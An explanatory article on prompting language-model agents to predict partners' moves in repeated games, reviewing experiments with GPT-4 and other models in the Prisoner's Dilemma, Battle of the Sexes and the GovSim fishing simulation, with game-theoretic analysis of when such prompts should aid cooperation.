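# Prompting language-model agents to predict partners' moves in repeated games

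## What are the models asked to do, and in which games?

Language models are computer programs that continue text. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, and users steer them with a prompt, the text that the model continues. When a model makes decisions in an environment rather than only conversing, researchers usually call it a language-model agent. These agents interact repeatedly with people and with one another. Researchers study this behavior with repeated games, a tool from economics in which the same players play the same game for several rounds and see the earlier moves. Some researchers have also tried to make the agents cooperate better by changing the prompt. They ask the model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, or to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

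Much of this work goes back to two sets of experiments. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2022 and 2023 play two-player games against each other and against simple programs. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 then played against 195 people. In the other set of experiments, groups of agents live off a common resource.

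### The games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each either cooperate or defect. Akata and colleagues used the following points, with the player's own points first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Player defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 10 instead of 8 if the partner cooperates and 5 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two defectors get only 5 each, while two cooperators get 8 each. The exact numbers can vary. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) gives the general pattern as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone.

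In the Battle of the Sexes (a name Akata and colleagues call archaic), a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Player picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In this game, neither player gains by going alone, and they disagree only about where to meet. If they go to football in all ten rounds, one earns 100 points and the other 70. If they alternate between their preferred places, each earns 85. People who play the game repeatedly often end up taking turns, so a model that cannot do so will be hard for them to play with.

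The third game, GovSim, is a simulation with more players, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake full of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to take, then see one another's harvests and talk. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to a ceiling, so the resource can replace only harvests up to a certain size, called the sustainability threshold. A group that keeps exceeding this threshold will eventually destroy its own income.

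### How a table of points becomes a prompt

A language model reads text, so the experimenters have to put the payoff table into words. Akata and colleagues turned each of its four cells into a sentence of the form "if you choose this and the other player chooses that, you win so many points and the other player wins so many". Their prompt opens with a line explaining that the game runs for ten rounds with the same partner. These rules come next, followed by the history of play (empty at first), the number of the current round, and a question about which option the model chooses.

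If the partner is also a language model, it gets the same text written from its own point of view. Once both have answered, a program looks up the points, adds a sentence to each player's history, such as "In round 1, you chose J, the other player chose F, and neither of you won anything," and sends out the longer prompts. By the tenth round, the prompt contains nine such sentences. The model itself doesn't change between rounds, so anything it learns about its partner must come from reading this record again each time, which researchers call in-context learning.

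Akata and colleagues used neutral labels like F and J throughout and kept the description bare, because the Prisoner's Dilemma very probably appears many times in a model's training text and a word like "defect" has moral connotations. An option with that name might attract or repel the model for reasons that have little to do with the points. As a check, they also tried other letters, changed the order of the options, and replaced points with dollars or coins. GovSim's agents, by contrast, have names and occupations (John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke are all fishermen), and Piatti and colleagues tried to word the instructions so that they would nudge the agents toward neither greed nor cooperation.

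Another setting, temperature, determines how much chance affects a move. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. At a high temperature the program sometimes picks an unlikely token, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Akata and colleagues used temperature zero and asked for a one-token answer, so the move is whichever of F and J has the higher probability. This makes the games easy to reproduce, but a model that favors J by 51 to 49 plays exactly like one that favors it by 99 to 1, and repeating a game adds almost no information. Piatti and colleagues also used temperature zero and ran each simulation five times. Fontana and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and played every game 100 times, which lets them report how often a model cooperates in a given round, with a margin of error.

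A model will output a letter whether or not it understands the game. Akata and colleagues left several smaller open models out of their main experiments because these picked the option listed first in the prompt more than 95% of the time. Fontana and colleagues quizzed their three models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) during play about the rules, past moves and running totals. The models answered most questions correctly 80 to 100% of the time, but Llama 2 did so only after the researchers put the totals into the prompt, because it was poor at adding them up.

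The length of the game history in the prompt also affected Llama 2's play. Against a partner that always defected, Llama 2 switched to steady defection within about five to ten rounds. When the prompt included the whole history, it then drifted back toward cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 showed no such dependence on history length. For at least one model, then, much of the apparent generosity came from the layout of the prompt.

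The three research groups also differ in the goals they give the model. Fontana and colleagues tell it to collect as many points as possible in the long run, and the fishermen in GovSim are told to optimise their long-run income. Akata and colleagues' basic prompt lists what each outcome is worth but states no goal, although they also tried versions that do.

### Scripted partners

When two language models play each other, it is hard to tell which of them caused a bad result, so experimenters often replace one with a scripted partner, code that follows a fixed rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues used a partner that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that defects in the first round and cooperates in all the others. The last tests forgiveness. In the Battle of the Sexes, they used two partners that each stick to one option and a third that alternates, starting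 with the option the other player prefers. The third imitates the turn-taking common among people. Fontana and colleagues mostly used partners that cooperate at random with a set probability, which they raised in steps from 0 to 1.

The advantage of a script is that the correct prediction is known. If the partner alternates, the experimenters can check in every round whether the model expects the right move and, separately, whether it acts on that expectation. The drawback is that none of these partners reacts to the model. A real person would probably retaliate against a defection, but the partner that defects once will go on cooperating however often the model takes advantage of it. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, would punish such behaviour, but Fontana and colleagues used it only as a pattern to compare with their models' play. Results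 against unresponsive scripts are therefore much better evidence of how a model treats a predictable partner than of how it would build a relationship with one that responds to its moves.

### Three kinds of instruction

Onto this basic prompt researchers have added extra text of three kinds. The wordings below are paraphrases.

| Instruction | What the model reads | Where the information comes from |
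|---|---|---|
| Predict, then act | Which option do you think the other player will choose? With that in mind, which do you choose? | The model's own reading of the history |
| A fact about the partner | The other player sometimes makes mistakes. | The experimenters |
| What if everyone did as you do? | As things stand, if each of you catches more than 10 tons, the lake will hold fewer fish next month. | The experimenters' calculation |

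Akata and colleagues call the request to predict and then act social chain-of-thought (SCoT), after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They mostly describe SCoT as having the model predict the partner's move and then choose its own, but elsewhere they write that the model imagines the possible actions and their outcomes before deciding. These tasks differ slightly, because a player can consider all four cells of a payoff table without predicting the partner's move. Both add an intermediate step that the basic version, with its one-token answer, lacks.

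Telling the model a fact about its partner makes the forecast partly or wholly unnecessary. Akata and colleagues tried two such facts on GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against a partner that defects once. When they told GPT-4 that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it that the other player can make mistakes, it started cooperating again after the defection. The first fact is more exact, and it describes a partner that a player can exploit without risk. The second gives an innocent explanation for the defection, and it had worked on human players in earlier research.

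Psychologists use the term universalization for asking "what if everyone did that?", and have found that people do this when they judge behaviour in situations like overfishing. The question has its roots in Kant's ethics. Unlike SCoT, it doesn't involve predicting what others will do. A fisherman can ask what would happen if all five took 30 tons while being quite sure that the other four will take 10. The two ways of thinking can lead to opposite moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who confidently predicts that the other will cooperate compares 8 points for cooperating with 10 for defecting, and so has a reason to defect, while a player who imagines both sides acting alike compares 8 points for cooperating with 5 for defecting, and so has a reason to cooperate.

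Piatti and colleagues placed a statement in each agent's memory instead of asking the agents the question. The statement gives the current limit and adds that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more. The agents in GovSim also reason at some length already, because the standard prompt includes an instruction to think step by step before giving a number. The two best-known prompts therefore differ in more than their content, because SCoT adds a reasoning step where there was none, while the universalization prompt gives new information to an agent that was already reasoning.

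### What counts as cooperation

In the Battle of the Sexes, the usual measure is successful coordination, the share of rounds in which both players pick the same option. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is joint cooperation, the share of rounds in which both cooperate. Fontana and colleagues count only the model's own cooperative moves, so a model that cooperates in every round against a partner that always defects scores 100% on their measure and zero on joint cooperation. Researchers also record points, which don't necessarily rise with any of these measures.

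In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that always cooperates, a model that always cooperates earns 80 points, with joint cooperation at 100%. A model that always defects earns 100 points, the most the payoff table allows, with joint cooperation at zero. When Akata and colleagues ranked their five models across many games, they divided each model's points by the most it could have won had both players served its interest in every round. GPT-4 came first in the Prisoner's Dilemma family with 0.871. This score measures one side's success, and with the payoffs above, a model can reach a perfect 1 only by defecting against a cooperating partner in all ten rounds. Conversely, with human partners, SCoT slightly raised joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not detectably change the people's average score.

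In the Battle of the Sexes, pairs that play differently can also have the same share of matched choices. A pair that always chooses football and a pair that takes turns both reach 100%, although one player in the football pair finishes 30 points behind the other. If one player always chooses football while the other alternates, they match in five rounds out of ten and earn 50 and 35 points. A coordination rate of 50% can therefore result from one player's stubbornness, and the record of individual moves is needed to distinguish this from two players who keep missing each other.

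Piatti and colleagues report six measures for GovSim because they argue that no single number can describe the state of the group. Survival time is the number of months, at most twelve, before the resource collapses, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve. Gain is an agent's total harvest. Efficiency compares the group's harvest with the best sustainable harvest. For a full lake of 100 tons, that is 50 tons a month, or 600 over the year. The last two measures are equality between the agents and over-usage, which is the share of individual harvests above the threshold.

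These measures can diverge widely. If each of the five fishermen takes one ton a month, the lake survives the year and the group catches 60 tons, an efficiency of 10%. If they instead empty the lake in the first month, they catch 100 tons, an efficiency of 16.7%, but have nothing left to fish. The first group therefore gets the best possible survival result but catches less fish. High equality doesn't imply survival either. Agents running on Llama-3-70B destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, yet scored 90.7 out of 100 for sharing it evenly.

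## When should predicting a partner lead to cooperation?

Predicting a partner's move helps a player only if the prediction could change what the player does. That depends on the payoffs. Game theorists check by calculating the player's best response, which is the move that earns it the most given what it expects the others to do. If the player is unsure what to expect, it averages the possible payoffs of each move, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the move with the highest average. Game theorists usually assume that the player cares only about its own points.

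### Matching a partner's choice

In the Battle of the Sexes, let p be the probability that the partner picks the player's favorite option. Choosing the favorite then earns 10p points on average, and choosing the other option earns 7(1 − p). The player should therefore give way when p is below 7/17, or about 0.41, and choose its favorite when p is above that value.

Against the scripted partner that alternates, a player that always insists on its preferred option earns 50 points over ten rounds. A player that predicts every move correctly and follows the prediction earns 85. A player that insists for four rounds, then notices the pattern and follows it, still earns 71. Cooperating here doesn't require generosity, because the move that helps the partner also earns the player the most.

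A forecast helps against the alternating partner only if it takes the order of the moves into account. This partner picks the player's favorite half of the time, so a player that only counts past moves would put p at 0.5. Because that is above 0.41, its best response is to insist in every round, as a player with no forecast might. Even a player that notices the order should give way only if it is at least 59% sure that the partner will pick the less attractive option.

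Two players that predict each other's moves can still fail to coordinate. If each expects the other to insist on its favorite, both give way and neither scores. In one equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone), both choose at random and pick their own favorite with probability 10/17. They then match in about 48% of rounds and earn roughly 4.1 points each per round, less than half of the 8.5 they would earn by taking turns. A scripted partner removes this difficulty because it never tries to predict the player.

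### The next move in a dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating earns 8p points on average, and defecting earns 10p + 5(1 − p), which is 5 + 5p. Defecting therefore earns 5 − 3p more, which ranges from 5 points when the partner is certain to defect to 2 points when the partner is certain to cooperate. A player that is maximizing only its own points can ignore its prediction of the next move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work.

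A small change in the payoffs makes the prediction matter again. In the stag hunt, two hunters who hunt a stag together get 4 points each, a hunter who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If p is the probability that the partner hunts the stag, hunting it earns 4p points on average, so it is the better choice when p is above 3/4. Some critics think this game is a better model of situations where people find cooperation difficult but possible. If they are right, results from the Prisoner's Dilemma understate how often an accurate forecast would help.

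The conclusion also changes if the player cares about its partner. Suppose it values each of the partner's points half as much as one of its own. If the partner is sure to cooperate, cooperating is worth 8 + 4 = 12 and defecting is worth 10. If the partner is sure to defect, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth 7.5. This player should cooperate when p, the probability that the partner cooperates, is above 5/9, so a prediction can lead it to either cooperate or defect. Developers train language models to be helpful, and the basic prompt of Akata and colleagues states no goal, so a model might well behave as if it gave the partner's points some weight.

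### The partner's reaction

In a repeated game, a move can also change what the partner does later, so the player has to predict the rule the partner follows. This is harder than predicting the partner's next move. The table shows how many points three plans earn over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against four kinds of partner.

| Partner | Always cooperate | Cooperate, then defect in round 10 | Always defect |
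|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 80 | 82 | 100 |
| Tit for tat | 80 | 82 | 55 |
| Defects forever after one defection | 80 | 82 | 55 |
| Always defects | 0 | 5 | 50 |

Against tit for tat, an agent that always defects earns 10 points in the first round and 5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 55. An agent that cooperates for nine rounds earns 72 points, and defecting in the last round, when the partner can no longer respond, brings the total to 82. Against a partner that always cooperates, each defection earns 10 points and the partner never retaliates.

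The partners in the top three rows all cooperate in the first round and keep cooperating for as long as the player does. A player could therefore predict every next move perfectly and still not know whether constant defection would score 27 points fewer or 18 more than the plan in the middle column. It can find out by defecting once and then cooperating while it waits for the reply. If the partner plays tit for tat, the player can still reach 76 points, 6 fewer than without the test. If the partner cooperates unconditionally, the player can exploit it from then on and reach 98. But if the partner never forgives, the player can score at most 55.

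The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Li weighed this risk when designing Adaptive Pavlov, a program that identifies its opponent in the opening rounds and then plays the best strategy against it. Li could have identified many common opponents within three moves by having the program defect first. Instead, he had it play tit for tat for the first six rounds, which gave less information but kept cooperation possible with unforgiving opponents. The program won its tournament, partly because Li had guessed correctly that few opponents would cooperate unconditionally.

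The scripts that Akata and colleagues used in the Prisoner's Dilemma never react to the other player's moves, so a player that understands this and wants points should defect against all of them.

Even when a partner responds to a player's moves, predicting the response doesn't always favor cooperation. In the Battle of the Sexes, a partner might give way permanently after one round in which both players insist on their preferred option. A player that predicts this earns 90 points by insisting, 5 more than by taking turns.

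Retaliation has the most influence when the game has no fixed end. Suppose the partner defects forever after a single defection, and let d be the probability that another round follows the present one. A player who defects gains 2 points now (10 instead of 8) but loses 3 points in every later round (5 instead of 8). The expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d), so cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when 3d/(1 − d) is at least 2, or d is at least 0.4. At d = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the player can expect 80 points from cooperating and 55 from defecting.

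A long future makes cooperation possible in a repeated game, but whether it happens depends partly on what the players expect of each other. If each expects the other to defect whatever happens, both do best by defecting. According to the folk theorem in game theory, games of this kind have equilibria with any proportion of mutual cooperation, from none to all.

### Why a known last round matters

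When players know which round is the last, as in the ten-round games of Akata and colleagues, backward induction can undermine the argument for cooperation. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so each player defects. In round nine, both players know that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

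Against tit for tat, defecting only in round ten earns 82. But if the partner reasons the same way and will defect in round ten whatever the player does, waiting until round ten earns 77, while defecting from round nine earns 79. Each player gains 2 points by starting to defect one round before the other, until no cooperative round remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constant defection by both sides is the only solution in which each player's plan is a best reply to the other's at every point the game could reach.

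This conclusion needs strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also expect a defection in round ten even after the partner has cooperated for nine rounds and so given plenty of evidence that it does not follow the theory. Small doubts can restore cooperation. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks its partner might be playing tit for tat, the game has equilibria in which both defect only near the end. In experiments with many rounds, people behave much the same whether or not the length is fixed, except in the last few rounds.

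The textbook answer for a game of ten known rounds is to defect throughout, but this predicts human partners' moves poorly. A player that expects a human partner to reciprocate has a selfish reason to cooperate for most of the game. A model that defects is not necessarily following the textbook reasoning, either. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance that the game would continue.

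### Supposing that everyone acts alike

An agent that universalizes supposes that the other players act as it does, instead of predicting what they will do. In GovSim, say the lake holds 100 tons and each of the five agents takes x tons. The remaining 100 − 5x tons double, so the stock recovers fully if 2(100 − 5x) ≥ 100, which allows each agent at most 10 tons. The total catch of 5x follows from the supposition that the other four agents copy the first, so the agent can find this limit without estimating what they will probably take.

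Whether predicting a partner should lead to cooperation depends on what the player wants to achieve. If the stock has fallen to 60 tons, a harvest of 6 tons per player keeps it at 60, while 2 tons per player brings it back to 100. The player can work out the consequences of each harvest by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but it still has to decide which consequences are good enough.

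Considering what would happen if everyone took one ton too many is different from considering only the player's own effect. If one agent takes 11 tons and the others take 10, the lake returns to 98 tons, which hardly matters. If all five take 11, it returns to only 90. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) describes how people may judge an act that is harmless by itself to be wrong if it would do harm when everyone did it.

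Predicting that partners will be greedy gives a selfish player a reason to take more fish now. A ton left in the lake becomes two tons by the next month, as long as the lake is below its ceiling. Leaving it there benefits a selfish player only if the player expects to catch more than half of those two tons. Suppose the other four players take 20 tons each, leaving 20, and all five will divide next month's stock equally. If the fifth player takes 10 tons now, it will get 4 more next month, for a total of 14. If it takes all 20 now, it gets 20.

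If the other four will take 10 tons each whatever happens, the player can catch all the growth from the fish it leaves. It then does best to take 10 tons too, until a month it knows is the last, when it can take 60. An optimistic forecast can therefore lead a selfish player to hold back in this game, though such a forecast never does so in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The universalized harvest is 10 tons with either set of partners.

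Piatti and colleagues tested the two kinds of calculation separately, with 150 generated problems for each. In the first set, the model has to work out the sustainability threshold, given that all participants harvest equally. In the second, it has to form its own belief about how much the other participants will take. Models that did better on either set tended to sustain the resource for longer in the simulation.

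Economists call their formal version of universalization Kantian optimization. In its simplest form, according to *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016), each player chooses the action that would be best for itself if everyone else took the same action. Such a player cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Kantian optimization* (Roemer, 2015) shows that in simple economic models, including the use of a commonly owned resource, players who reason in a related way do better than players who each respond selfishly to the others.

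The supposition is close to a forecast when the partner is a copy of the player. If the partner makes the same move with probability q, a player that cooperates averages 8q points and one that defects averages 10 − 5q, so cooperation looks better when q is above 10/13, or about 0.77. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. The player's move is evidence of what its copy will do but doesn't cause the copy's move, and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. The question has practical importance for language models because two copies of a model at temperature zero that read the same description of a Prisoner's Dilemma should give the same answer.

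Unlike the players, researchers who write the prompts can change every agent's behavior at once. Piatti and colleagues placed their universalization statement in the memory of all five agents, so its assumption that everyone would act alike had a good chance of being correct. An agent may do much worse if it universalizes but its partners do not.

Sloev and Lianos (2026) work out such a case in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*. Two players contribute to a public good that benefits both equally, and each loses points for its own contribution, at a rate that rises as it contributes more. A selfish player considers what would happen if it alone changed its contribution, while a Kantian player considers what would happen if both contributions were multiplied by the same factor. When the two meet, the Kantian contributes more and ends up with less than it would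 have earned if both had been selfish. For example, suppose each unit contributed gives both players 1 point, and a player who contributes x loses x²/2 points. Two selfish players then earn 1.5 each and two Kantians earn 2 each, but in a mixed pair the Kantian earns about 1.31 and the selfish player about 2.12.

Sloev and Lianos also show that a Kantian can protect itself from a selfish partner by applying its test only to the part of each contribution above the selfish level. A selfish partner contributes nothing above that level, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so the Kantian does best by contributing no more than its partner does. Two Kantians can still reach the cooperative result. The protection works because the calculation now depends on what the partner actually contributes.

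Universalizing also requires a decision about what counts as the same act. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players score in every round if the same act means choosing football or following a rule of taking turns, but neither scores if it means choosing one's own favorite. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, find a similar ambiguity with two countries that reduce pollution at different costs. If each country imagines both scaling their reductions by the same factor, the country with lower costs gets a payoff of 2.19 and the other gets 1.83. If they imagine scaling their spending instead, both get 2.03. The ambiguity matters much less in GovSim, where five agents in the same position can all take the same harvest.

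Judging by the payoffs, SCoT is therefore most likely to help in coordination games, where following a correct prediction of the next move can raise both players' scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a correct prediction need not increase cooperation, because a player that recognizes an unconditional cooperator can score more by defecting. If SCoT still makes a model cooperate more in a dilemma, the model is doing more than choosing its best selfish response to the partner's next move. It may be anticipating how the partner will react or giving some weight to the partner's points, but we can't tell which from the cooperation rate alone.

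## Does predicting the partner's move help GPT-4 coordinate with programs and people?

Akata and colleagues tested SCoT on GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game where the prompt should be most useful. With it, GPT-4 matched most programs' choices far more often and people's choices somewhat more often. But with a partner that takes turns, matches rose from 50% of rounds to 80% when GPT-4 was player 1 and fell from 50% to 30% when it was player 2.

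The study's 2023 preprint covers three OpenAI models, and the 2025 article adds Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five models came out by mid-2023, before developers began selling models trained to reason at length before they answer.

### Six families of games

Akata and colleagues began by surveying games in which two players have two options each. Every model played every game for ten rounds against every model, including itself, both as player 1 and as player 2. A score of 1 is the best possible result for the model.

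| Family | What distinguishes it | Games played | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | Each player's best option also leads to the best result for both | 324 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma family | Defecting pays each player, but both lose by it | 63 | 0.871 |
| Unfair | One player can always win by playing well | 171 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | No pair of choices is stable | 162 | 0.806 |
| Biased | Both gain by matching but prefer different options | 396 | 0.798 |
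| Second best | Both do better by settling for their second-best result | 108 | 0.763 |

GPT-4 had the highest score in all six families and 0.854 overall. The other models ranged from 0.697 (Llama 2) to 0.839 (text-davinci-003).

The total of 1,224 games is probably left over from the preprint. Akata and colleagues gave the same total in 2023, when they had only three models. Three models make nine pairings, and 136 games per pairing gives 1,224. Five models make 25 pairings, which would give 3,400 games.

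The researchers concluded from the scores that GPT-4 does well when a game rewards self-interest and poorly when it requires coordination. The gap between 0.871 and 0.798 is weak evidence for this, because the highest joint score a pair can reach differs between games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players who take turns perfectly score only 0.85 each. GPT-4 also did worse in the second-best games than in the biased ones. The individual games, which the researchers examined next, provide better evidence.

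### A partner that takes turns

The Battle of the Sexes belongs to the biased family. As player 1, GPT-4 prefers football, and the scripted partner alternates between football and ballet, starting with football. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds, so it earned 50 points instead of the 85 it could have earned by alternating too.

Akata and colleagues ran two further tests to find out whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern or had recognized it without acting on it. In the first, GPT-4 was still a player, but they also asked it, "Which option do you predict the other player will choose". Its predictions were correct from round 5 onward. In the second, they presented the same history as a game between two strangers and asked GPT-4 to predict one player's next move. Its predictions were correct from round 3 onward.

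So GPT-4 could have earned more by acting on the forecasts it was able to make. Following its predictions from round 5 would have earned it 71 points, and following the onlooker's from round 3, 78 points.

The two tests also partly answer Fontana and colleagues' criticism that the preprint and several other early studies assume models understand the rules and history in their prompts. Correct predictions are good evidence that GPT-4 could follow the history. They don't show whether it understood the payoffs, because a list of past moves is enough to predict an alternating partner.

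GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option when the researchers changed the wording of the prompt. It matched its partner in exactly half the rounds for every combination of letters and payment units they tried. It also failed to alternate when they presented the game as part of a cooking competition or a collaborative project.

The researchers then changed the payoffs in steps, from a game in which GPT-4 should prefer football to one in which it should prefer ballet. GPT-4 switched to whichever option had the higher payoff for it and chose that one constantly, so a simple bias toward one letter is an unlikely explanation. GPT-4's stubbornness with the basic prompt is therefore well established. The main article reports no comparable series of checks for SCoT, so we know much less about how stable that solution is.

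### What SCoT changed

The exact wording of the SCoT prompt is in the article's supplement and published code. In the main text, Akata and colleagues mostly describe it as asking for a prediction, but also as asking the model to imagine possible actions and their outcomes, an idea they took partly from training programs for autistic children. A press release from Helmholtz Munich, the research center where Akata works, describes it more loosely as having the model consider the other player's perspective.

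These descriptions may all fit a single prompt, but they explain an improvement differently. A player that imagines outcomes may give way because it notices that a mismatch scores nothing, without any idea what the partner will do next.

The article's main example is GPT-4 as player 1 against the alternating partner. According to a heat map with one colored cell for each pair of players, GPT-4 with SCoT matched its partner in 80% of rounds and chose football in 70%. It must therefore have chosen football in all five rounds in which the partner did, and in two of the five in which the partner chose ballet. The researchers also report that GPT-4 alternated from round 5, so the two mismatches must have been in rounds 2 and 4.

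| Rounds | Partner's choice | GPT-4, basic prompt | GPT-4 with SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Football | Football, 10 points each time | Football, 10 points each time |
| 2, 4 | Ballet | Football, no points | Football, no points |
| 6, 8, 10 | Ballet | Football, no points | Ballet, 7 points each time |
| Total | | 50 points | 71 points |

The partner's total rises from 35 to 65, a larger gain than GPT-4's. In the preprint, Akata and colleagues say the alternation starts in round 6 instead of round 5. Either round fits these moves, because GPT-4 chose football in round 5, as it had in every earlier round, and first gave way in round 6.

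Without SCoT, GPT-4 could predict the partner's moves from round 5, and with SCoT it played correctly from the same round. This timing is some evidence that it was acting on its predictions.

#### The same partner from the other side

Each pair played twice, switching roles. As player 2, GPT-4 scores more for matching on ballet, and the alternating partner starts with ballet. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 again kept choosing its higher-scoring option and matched in 50% of rounds. With SCoT it matched in only 30%, so it earned between 21 and 30 points instead of 50. Averaged over the two roles, SCoT raised matching with the alternating partner from 50% to 55%, a much smaller gain than in the article's example. The article's text doesn't discuss this result.

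The heat map shows only the share of rounds that matched, so we can't tell from it which rounds failed. The first round probably did. As player 2 with SCoT, GPT-4 matched the partner that always chooses football in every round, so it must have opened with football. The first prompt is the same for every partner and the temperature was zero, so GPT-4 should also have opened with football against the alternating partner, which opened with ballet.

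After that, GPT-4 may have expected the partner to repeat its last move. This prediction works well against a partner that never changes its move, but it is wrong in every round against one that always switches.

#### Partners that never change

SCoT made its largest difference against partners that kept choosing GPT-4's less-preferred option. The table gives the share of rounds in which GPT-4 matched each scripted partner.

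| Scripted partner | Player 1, basic | Player 1, SCoT | Player 2, basic | Player 2, SCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks GPT-4's favorite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Always picks the other option | 60% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Alternates | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Akata and colleagues write that the basic GPT-4 plays well against partners that always choose the same option, which is true if that option is GPT-4's own favorite. But as player 2, GPT-4 chose ballet in all ten rounds against a partner that always chose football, and neither earned anything. With SCoT, it chose football from the start and earned 70 points.

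In the heat map, both versions of GPT-4 played both roles against eight partners: the three scripts, the four other models, and GPT-4 with the basic prompt. On average, GPT-4 matched these partners in 54% of rounds with the basic prompt and in 89% with SCoT. Most of the improvement comes from giving way to partners that rarely or never changed their choice. Some of these partners are nearly interchangeable, because Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 chose football in every round as player 1, as the football script did.

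When GPT-4 played itself with the basic prompt, the two players matched in 60% of rounds. When both used SCoT, they matched in all ten. People often end up taking turns, but these players chose football every time, so player 1 earned 100 points and player 2 earned 70.

When only one player used SCoT, that player gave way more often and scored less than its partner. As player 1, it matched the basic GPT-4 nine times, always on ballet, and scored 63 points to its partner's 90. As player 2, it matched ten times on football and scored 70 to its partner's 100. It still did better than it would have if both players had always chosen their own preferred option, which would have given each of them zero points.

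#### How much can one game establish?

All the match rates in the heat map are multiples of 10%, as they would be if each pair played a single ten-round game. One game per pair might seem enough, since repeating a game at temperature zero should produce the same moves.

GPT-4's games as player 2 give a reason to doubt this. Four of its partners chose football in every round: the football script, Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. GPT-4 should have received the same text in all four games and made the same moves. Instead, it matched these partners in zero, zero, one and six rounds. Either its answers varied despite the temperature setting, or the prompts differed in some detail.

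The 80% and the 30% against the alternating partner are both imprecise estimates, because results differ this much between games that should be identical. The average over many partners is more reliable. So is the finding that the basic GPT-4 keeps choosing its favorite against the alternating partner, because the researchers repeated this result in many versions.

### 195 human partners

A person, unlike a script, can respond to GPT-4 by giving way, holding out, or conceding first to propose taking turns. To test whether SCoT also helps GPT-4 coordinate with people, Akata and colleagues recruited 195 participants, with an average age of about 27, through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person had to answer questions about the rules correctly, then played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in random order.

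The researchers randomly assigned each participant to play both games with GPT-4 using either the basic prompt or SCoT. GPT-4 started the second game without any record of the first. Participants thought they might be playing a person or an artificial agent, and guessed which after each game. Everyone played GPT-4, which the researchers explained afterward. Participants earned £3 plus a small bonus for each point. The researchers excluded 21 players who did not choose within 20 seconds in at least one round.

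The table lists the estimated effect of SCoT on each outcome. The Bayes factor in the last column is how many times more likely the data are if SCoT has an effect than if it has none.

| Outcome | Estimate | Printed 95% interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, participants' score | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | 80.6 |
| Battle of the Sexes, matched choices | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | 13.4 |
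| Prisoner's Dilemma, participants' score | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 6.5 |
| Guess that the partner was human | 0.54 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 17.6 |

#### Matching in the Battle of the Sexes

People scored higher when GPT-4 used SCoT. The article plots average scores on a scale from 0 to 10, so the estimate of 0.74 most likely means points per round, or about 7 points over the game. (The methods section describes regression estimates as standardized, which would make the unit a standard deviation.)

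The matching result supports reading the reported 0.74 as points per round. Researchers usually analyze yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, where an estimate of 0.33 multiplies the odds of a match by 1.39. If the basic GPT-4 matched people in 40 to 60% of rounds, this adds about 8 percentage points. A match is worth 8.5 points on average when each player gets its favorite equally often, so the extra matches would raise a player's score by about 0.7 per round, close to the reported 0.74.

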